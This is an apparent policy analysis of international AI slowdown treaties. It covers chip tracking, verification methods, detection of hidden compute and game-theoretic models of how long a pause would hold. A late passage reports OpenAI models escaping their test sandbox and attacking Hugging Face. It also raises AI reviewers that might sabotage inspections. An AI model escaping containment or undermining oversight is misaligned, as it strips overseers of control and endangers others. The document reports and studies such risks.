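| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Register and open to monitoring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; accept possible limits on production | Train nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP; stop research that would advance general AI or improve AI chips | The United States and China must agree with each other; other members have no vote |
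| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Keep nearly all chips in sites that the other side audits | Publish research methods and stay below a shared ceiling | The two powers must move the ceiling together; others have little say |
| Compute cap (Miotti) | Report large concentrations of chips | Build, own and use no AI above 10²⁴ FLOP | Little at first; a future agency would adjust the limits |
| Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Accept built-in limits, a registry and production quotas | Train nothing above an agreed number of FLOP | Depends on who sets the limits and issues licences |

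### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A requires a long series of decisions about how fast to raise the ceiling, which training methods to ban and when to pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for making these decisions.

The critic's main example is an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. The method could be extremely valuable, but regulators judge a model by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators are willing to allow the method, but American regulators want a ban. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban if the United States adopts it too. More generally, the AI Futures Project expects countries to ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining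 clout", considers unsafe.

The critic replies that governments sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure that can produce a different result from the one a stronger country could impose. Governments would especially want such a procedure before accepting this deal, because the deal would leave each able to destroy much of the other's AI industry.

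The critic also sees no reason to expect good decisions when countries bargain based on their power. The countries in the scenario choose wisely, but that may only reflect its writers' hopes. The missing procedure may not be an oversight, since a procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, likewise argues that a shared fear of AI would not settle who sets the capability thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military.

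Kokotajlo answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose a specific institution that would work better, and said the group might design one later. Even without one, he argued, open research and the threat of mutual destruction of compute would significantly improve on the present race, in which governments see much less of what developers are doing.

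The critic was not satisfied, because the lack of structure could prevent governments from signing at all. A leader would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger of putting the national economy at the mercy of the country's greatest rival. Kokotajlo's answer is reasonable as a comparison between Plan A and an unregulated race, but it does little to show how the two governments would get from the race to Plan A.

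Arms control offers him some support. The 1972 SALT agreements had no judge to rule on suspected violations. American and Soviet delegates discussed them in private in the Standing Consultative Commission, which could decide nothing unless both governments agreed. But SALT fixed its main limits in advance, so the delegates mostly had to interpret them. Plan A leaves its most important limits for later, when the stakes will be higher and the two countries' relative strength may have changed.

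### Whether a procedure would create a supranational authority

The simplest way to fill the gap is for the two powers to agree in advance that a new training method stays illegal until both approve it. The MIRI draft already works this way for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a rule gives nobody authority over either power, since each keeps a veto and the ban stays in place if they disagree.

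This favours a halt over controlled growth. If negotiators under a halt cannot agree on anything new, hardware stays at its current level, as intended. Under Plan A, deadlock would stop the ceiling from rising, and the country that gained most from delay could demand concessions before agreeing to raise it. A halt therefore needs less government than a managed slowdown, even though it restricts hardware more.

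Such an agreement would still need new decisions to keep pace with better algorithms. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block a permanent tightening. Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing a timetable into the treaty. For example, the limit might fall by 65 per cent each year, roughly the rate needed to offset recent algorithmic progress, unless both powers agreed to change it. If they could not agree, the limit would keep falling. But if the timetable proved too harsh, either power could refuse to relax it, and the other might choose to leave the treaty.

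Voting would transfer more power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* distinguishes unanimity, where every member has a veto, from majority voting and from weighted voting, where some members' votes count for more. If the United States and China were the only members and had equal votes, a majority would require both to agree. Weighting votes by compute would let the United States win every time, while weighting them by population would let China win. If other countries joined, they could break ties, but China would probably object to a group full of American allies, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

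The two powers could instead submit disputes to a panel, with members chosen by each side and a chair acceptable to both. If its rulings were binding, neither power could veto a decision against itself. The panel would then be a supranational authority by the definition used here, though its scope would be very narrow.

Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI law already lets the European Commission update the FLOP threshold for closer regulation without full approval from the European Parliament. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes much further and proposes an international organisation that would hold most of the leading compute in a few secure sites. The organisation would initially make decisions in a similar way to the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1952 that community's executive could give binding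 orders to the coal and steel industries of six countries.

Such a panel would still be far from a world government. The United States and China could leave the agreement, keep their armies and ignore the panel on every other subject. They could also disable it, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Acheson recognized in the dispute over the Baruch Plan that no voting rule can make a great power obey. A ruling against either country would hold only while that country preferred obeying it to ending the agreement. Still, a leader may find it easier to give way to a panel than to a rival.

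## Whether forbidden hardware and training could be detected

Someone must discover a violation before a panel can rule on it or a rival can respond to it. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, would begin with counting chips. A halt on hardware might need little more, but a limit on training would also require inspectors to determine what the chips are computing.

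### From the factory to the computation

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, as Scher and Thiergart of MIRI note in their 2024 survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors at these plants could record the identity of each AI chip as it left. Buyers and sellers would report every later sale to a central register of owners and locations. Governments would declare all the sites in their territory that house AI chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the register. The inspectors would then visit the sites to confirm that the chips were there and check how they were being used.

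The count compares the number of chips a country should have with the number found at its declared sites. Suppose factories shipped a million chips to a country, and their owners later scrapped 20,000 and exported 30,000. The declared sites should then hold 950,000. If they hold 930,000, then 20,000 are unaccounted for. Nvidia made a similar comparison when it found far fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported.

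Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips on a site's list were missing, a random check of 300 entries would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Cameras could detect chips being removed between visits. IAEA inspectors compare nuclear plants with their building plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests doing the same for data centres to check for undeclared rooms.

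Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and governments would resist inspections of the ones that run their classified networks. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a building's size is becoming a less reliable guide to what its owner can train.

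| Task for inspectors | Halt on acquiring chips | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory | Needed | Needed |
| Follow sales | Needed | Needed |
| Match chips to declared sites | Needed | Needed |
| Visit sites and count | Needed | Needed |
| Check what the chips compute | Not needed | Needed |
| Search for old chips that nobody declared | Needed only if the agreement caps a country's total | Needed |

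Under a halt, owners may use their chips for any purpose, so inspectors would never have to read their code. If factories stopped making AI chips altogether, inspectors would mainly have to confirm that production had stopped and that existing chips stayed where they were. Undeclared chips bought before the agreement would not break a ban on new purchases, but they could be used for forbidden training under a limit on training.

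### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model and answering users' questions use the same kinds of arithmetic, so inspectors cannot easily tell them apart from outside. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records every job and inspectors confirm as many records as they can. The operator must then show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

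This is a demanding standard. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. To prove that none of this computation went into a training run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for 99.7 per cent of it. Even an honest operator's records may not be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

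Inspectors could check what a job does by reading its code, or by rerunning short pieces of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model that answers questions, since this requires sending only small amounts of text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting connections one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon, although better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it. If none of these methods works, inspectors can still confirm that the operator has switched the chips off.

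More ambitious designs would put a secure processor beside each AI chip in a sealed box. The processor would report or restrict what the chip did, and the box would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes collecting evidence where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, so that neither side would need to trust the processors inside.

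### What is ready and what would take years

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each method and put it into use.

| Purpose | Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Registers, inspections of factories and data centres, satellite images, interviews | Under 1 year |
| Locate chips | Joint checks on everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
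| Locate chips | Chips that reveal their rough location through the timing of signals to known servers | 2–4 years |
| Check use | Inspectors reading code | 1–2 years |
| Check use | Restricted connections between groups of chips | 1–2 years |
| Check use | Rerunning parts of declared jobs | 1–5 years |
| Check use | A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| Check use | Secure processors attached to chips | 2–5 years |

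The survey gives most of these figures with low confidence, and they assume as much political determination as the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found that most methods needed years of development, but generous access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology.

Other assessments agree that human inspectors can already do checks that monitoring devices cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a commentary on the MIRI draft, warns that current remote monitoring devices probably have security flaws that chip owners could exploit. It also predicts that checking chip use will become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI keeps advancing before a treaty begins.

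The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing secure hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) estimates that Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

Work on verification has begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to coordinate construction of a whole data centre that outsiders could verify. The two pilots involve a few racks, whereas a treaty would have to cover millions of chips.

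Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know of. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they compare eight sets of proposals and conclude that inspectors could control both declared and newly made chips, because in the worst case operators could switch off the declared chips and factories could stop making new ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, as dangerous AI comes to need less hardware.

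Their conclusion covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. It still favours a hardware halt, because shutting down production is close to the aim of a halt, whereas it would be a drastic last resort under a treaty meant to let the industry keep growing.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Governments could limit training before secure chips are available by letting inspectors monitor the people who use the chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They would walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

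Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, point out that AI companies already keep most of these records. Many also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Inspectors would mainly need permission to see them, and could use AI systems to pick out suspicious material for people to review.

Such access could support rules that nobody could enforce by counting chips. Inspectors could examine the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could also measure how much an existing model had improved through further training, and forbid its release if the gain was too large. Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown requires political will but not "a single new invention".

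Full-time inspectors have long worked in other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Choussat and Khoja also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

The proposal is convincing for companies that both governments know about. It would be hard to hide a training run lasting weeks from somebody who could see the code, the machines and the list of jobs every day. But a rival's inspectors would also see the company's most valuable secrets, whereas the warhead inspectors could count weapons without learning how to build them. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets already leak through published research, employees who change jobs, spies and hackers. That may be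 true of many research ideas, but seeing all of a company's code would still help a competitor a great deal. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might come to guard its AI code and models as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

Sceptics also fear that a state could feed false information to monitoring devices. Choussat and Khoja reply that human inspectors reduce this danger, since they can compare the records with what they see and hear around them. Inspectors cannot inspect a project that they do not know exists, so Choussat and Khoja rely on production and sales records to find hidden projects, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Whole-lab inspection could therefore replace the technology for checking what chips are doing, but governments would still have to track the chips.

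Detection may also become harder as AI systems take over more of the research. People could not read everything that thousands of AI workers produced, so inspectors would depend on AI reviewers. Scher points out that the inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody had manipulated the reviewers and that the reviewers were not trying to sabotage the inspection.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

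Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One image-recognition program they cite found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every smaller one. Small sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners did try, inspectors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for.

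Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied clusters as small as 16 H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft. With its servers and cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It also runs day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power when closed. Parshall finds that a cluster with its own electricity meter would almost always be easy to identify.

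The data may not directly identify a disguised cluster, but they still show which buildings use enough power to be worth inspecting. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Larger clusters have fewer possible locations: one able to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, leaving inspectors around fifty industrial sites to check.

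Power companies already search for hidden electricity use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. Each site used about as much power as 16 H100s. The provincial electricity company compared readings from different parts of its network to locate the losses and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

Parshall's method suits a government looking for private violators within its borders. A cheating government could withhold or alter the data, so an agreement would have to give foreign inspectors their own access to the electricity network. The study also does not cover sites that generate their own power.

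People may be the best source of information about a secret state project. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. A similar American programme for financial crime gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, perhaps tens of thousands of whom have the relevant skills. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

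None of this would reliably find very small clusters. According to Scher, developing about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A ban on research would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and testing them properly takes more hardware.

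### What the untracked chips could do

Even very good tracking would miss some chips. Suppose a country has 20 million H100-equivalents and tracks 98.5 per cent of them, the target in Plan A. The other 300,000, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), could perform

300,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is nearly twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and about 900 times the MIRI draft's limit.

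The real figures differ by country.

| Stock | Untracked 1.5 per cent | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025: 2 million | 30,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| United States, end of 2025: 15 million | 225,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| United States, end of 2026: about 40 million | 600,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is a projection. It assumes that the world added 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, and that the United States kept its recent 78 per cent share.

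At the other extreme, 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier figure of two years assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. A cluster of that size poses little danger today, but a few hundred thousand untracked chips could be dangerous.

Whether 98.5 per cent is good enough depends on what the agreement is for. It probably is if two countries with similar stocks of chips only want to make sure that neither gets far ahead. A government that put all its untracked chips into a secret project would have one chip for every 66 in its rival's legal data centres. The project would start far behind and, because those data centres would still be training models, would fall further behind over time.

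The comparison is less reassuring when one country has many more chips than the other. China's 30,000 untracked chips would equal 0.2 per cent of the American stock at the end of 2025, but America's 225,000 untracked chips would equal 11 per cent of China's stock. The country with fewer chips therefore has more reason to demand strict tracking.

An absolute cap on training is much harder to protect, because legal data centres must also stop at the cap, which leaves a secret project with no legal competitor ahead of it. If the 300,000 chips worked together, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half hours. To ensure that a violator needed at least two years, inspectors could miss only about 40 of the country's 20 million chips, so they would have to track 99.9998 per cent of them. A hardware halt is closer to the agreement that preserves a balance, since known developers could keep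 training with the chips they have.

### The chance of finding a secret project

Parshall calculates how many inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. The basic principle is simple. If a project has *n* sites and inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the possible locations, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If forbidden activity were spread across 100 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 3 per cent of all possible locations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those sites. If it were spread across ten, they would have to visit 26 per cent. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency carries out now.

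Estimates for a state-run project are much less precise. In the online debate about Plan A, one participant thought it more than 70 per cent likely that spies would uncover a secret project if governments had already dismantled the chip supply chain. That figure is a personal judgement. The AI Futures Project has modelled secret projects, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports continuing disagreement within the team and substantial uncertainty about the results.

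Several imperfect methods can together give a good chance of detection. If satellites, electricity data and informants each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a project, and their failures were unrelated, the combined chance would be about 66 per cent. In practice the failures would be partly related, because a small project has fewer buildings to photograph, uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk.

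Inspectors also have to find the project in time. Parshall aims for discovery within two years, which is how long 20,000 H100s would take to perform 10²⁷ FLOP without interruption. At 40 per cent utilisation, 300,000 H100s could do the same work in 14 weeks. The larger cluster would be easier to detect because it would draw nearly 500 megawatts, as much as 400,000 American homes, but inspectors would have only a few months to find it.

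## Whether rival powers would join an agreement and keep it

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter its country. The government may refuse because it wants to cheat, or because it fears what an honest inspection would reveal to a rival. Rivals have still accepted inspections before, usually after refusing them for years.

### What rivals have accepted before

The 1972 SALT agreements relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union would not admit American inspectors, a policy that Mikhail Gorbachev's government later changed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and visited its bases at short notice. Some also lived beside a missile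 plant in the other country and checked what left it, much as inspectors would have to watch chip factories under a halt. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons.

No authority above the two countries enforced these treaties, and they lasted only while both governments wanted them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

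The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers far more states, including every member of the UN. It began with cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and later became a near-total ban. Members may not trade in the banned chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and customers. Rich members also pay poorer ones to switch to substitutes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of how long a pause in AI development could last, cites Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply.

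The protocol also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

An agreement on AI chips could copy the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, as the MIRI draft does by denying them chips. But companies had affordable substitutes for most of the ozone-destroying chemicals covered by the protocol, and nobody expected those chemicals to provide a military advantage. AI chips have no substitute, and both Washington and Beijing regard them as a source of military power. The US-Soviet missile treaties are a closer comparison because they also limited military power, but they left each side able to retaliate if the other cheated, which a halt on chips might not do.

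### Why openness can be dangerous

Two rivals that cut their weapons equally could save money without changing the balance between them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that such agreements are rare because each side must be open enough to show that it is complying, but that much openness may also show its rival where and how to attack. If no level of inspection can verify compliance without making a state too vulnerable, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

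After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who could search anywhere in Iraq for forbidden weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself, and that government had good reason to expect another American attack. The Soviet Union had faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan.

Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that states should find it easiest to limit things a rival can count from a distance. SALT fits this pattern because it limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads inside each missile.

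Large data centres are also visible from space, so a government that declared them would tell a rival little it did not already know. A register that listed small sites, military sites and the power lines that supply them would be more sensitive, because a rival could use it to plan sabotage or air strikes. Inspectors who checked what the chips were computing would learn even more, including how a country's best models work and perhaps what its armed forces use them for. A hardware halt would therefore expose fewer secrets than a limit on training, because inspectors would only have to count chips.

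Governments could reduce the danger further by letting inspectors count the chips in a military data centre without connecting anything to its network, or by moving the chips used for secret work into a few sites and declaring how many chips those sites hold. Neither measure would help much if a government feared that its rival already intended to attack.

### How long a pause could hold

Gan models how long two rivals would each prefer to keep an agreement to stop improving their AI. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Under the agreement, both stop research that makes AI more capable and continue research that makes it safer. Each must then decide whether to comply or advance in secret.

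A follower that advances in secret makes progress in two ways. It does research of its own, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. In the simplest version of the model, a follower catches a halted leader after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the speed of diffusion compared with the follower's own research at the start. If *δ* is 13 per cent and diffusion begins 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up takes about 12 months. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about a year to respond.

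The full model adds hardware growth, with compute doubling every six months during the pause, although neither country uses it to improve its AI. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower that starts cheating after two years does its own research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day. The gap between the two countries' AI is the same after two years, but the follower could close it in less than half the time.

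| Months since the pause began | Time the follower would need to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

The response window shrinks as the catch-up time falls, so inspectors have to find a violation sooner. Faster detection costs more. At some point the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries, and that country prefers to race.

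Gan finds that point with a version of the two-state game. Each country values survival at 1 and control of what happens after advanced AI arrives at 4, and expects half of that control if nobody breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A country that advances pays 0.8 in development costs, while one that waits pays 0.2. The payoffs are then:

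- if both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- if both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- for a successful breakout: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

If one power cheats and the other catches it in time, the cheating power ends up in a race and gets 1.0. It does no better on average by cheating than by keeping the agreement if its chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 68 per cent. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32 per cent chance of finding the secret programme within the response window to remove the incentive to cheat.

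If inspectors would detect a secret programme an average of *m* times a month, the chance that it goes undetected for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Keeping that chance to at most 68 per cent requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Each country loses 27*m* from monitoring and will not accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w*, the response window, is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months after the pause begins.

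### How much the date depends on the assumptions

The date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose to illustrate the argument, and on the AI Futures Project's judgements of the follower's lag and its 12-month catch-up time. Different choices give very different dates, so 18.9 months is not a forecast.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still comply |
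|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| The victim needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The agreement never starts |

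For a planned pause of 36 months, the model covers only cheating that begins by month 31.8, because the pause would end on schedule before a later cheat could catch up.

Shared safety research makes the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is therefore less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is then enough. Inspectors would have to verify the safety work as well, but Gan calculates that sharing research would still help even if monitoring cost up to 27 per cent more.

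China's own research is probably faster than that of Gan's follower, which would shorten the agreement. At the start, Gan's follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, and its own research runs only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 13 per cent of America's. If both countries used the same share of their chips for research, China's own research would run at about 37 per cent of the American speed. That falls between two of Gan's cases, in which the agreement lasts 8.0 and 2.5 months. On the other hand, compute in Gan's model grows fourfold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter is rising only about 2.5-fold a year.

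The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes work after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If what matters is reaching it first, cheating would gain the follower little, and the agreement would be more stable than the example suggests.

Very high risk can also weaken the agreement. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent after a full 36-month pause. When Gan uses those figures in the game, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

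A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a low standard for something this important. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce its chance of success to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than three times what either would pay in the example. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspection itself weakens a country's defences.

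### What would change if hardware stopped growing too

Gan's catch-up time shrinks because the follower's compute keeps growing. The paper does not cover a pause combined with a hardware halt, but its equation for the follower can be used to estimate the effect. The table keeps Gan's starting values and changes only the growth of compute. The first row is Gan's result, and the other three are inferences from the equation.

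| Growth of compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 24 months | When it falls to 6.89 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 12.9 months | 8.0 months | About month 31 |
| 25 per cent a year | 14.5 months | 13.0 months | After about 11 years |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | Never |

If hardware growth were halted, a follower that cheated in the fifth year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated in the first month. A halt might therefore keep an agreement stable where a pause in training alone would not. Even slowing hardware growth to 25 per cent a year would remove most of the problem for a decade. A halt could also make costlier monitoring acceptable. If monitoring costs twice as much, both countries need a response window of 13.8 months. The follower's window of 15.1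 months would be long enough, but the leader's, which Gan sets at 12 months, would have to lengthen. It probably would if the leader's hardware were also frozen.

This result also assumes that algorithms stop improving. If researchers kept halving the compute needed for the same work every eight months, frozen chips would become more useful at close to the rate in the second row, and catch-up times would shrink again. A country could also cheat by adding chips in secret, so inspectors would still have to monitor the factories. Finally, the result applies to a pause in training supported by a hardware halt. Under a hardware halt alone, training would continue, and the gap between the two countries could widen or close.

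### What the companies asked for in 2026

The first serious evidence of what governments and their companies might accept in an agreement came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently in search of material about the test. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support international efforts to "pace" the automated development of AI.

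Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a more capable group of misbehaving models could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

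Its rivals largely agreed. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that AI development needed to slow down, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. According to the report, the companies could slow down whenever they liked, but competition, profit and the White House all push them not to.

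Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

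None of these measures would halt hardware growth. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The companies therefore support slower progress that preserves the American lead, on terms not designed to attract China.

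### The American position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection leaves some room for an agreement, since it would no longer apply if China agreed to stop and could prove it. But the Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might not change the American position at all.

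President Trump's position on AI regulation shifted during the autumn. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted in jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

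The American administration has been stricter in practice than its speeches suggest. After an executive order in June, it set up an unpublished system for reviewing leading models before release. It used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to restrict the release of another model. The government can evidently restrain its own companies when it sees a security threat, but it has not offered to do so as part of a bargain with China.

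### The Chinese position

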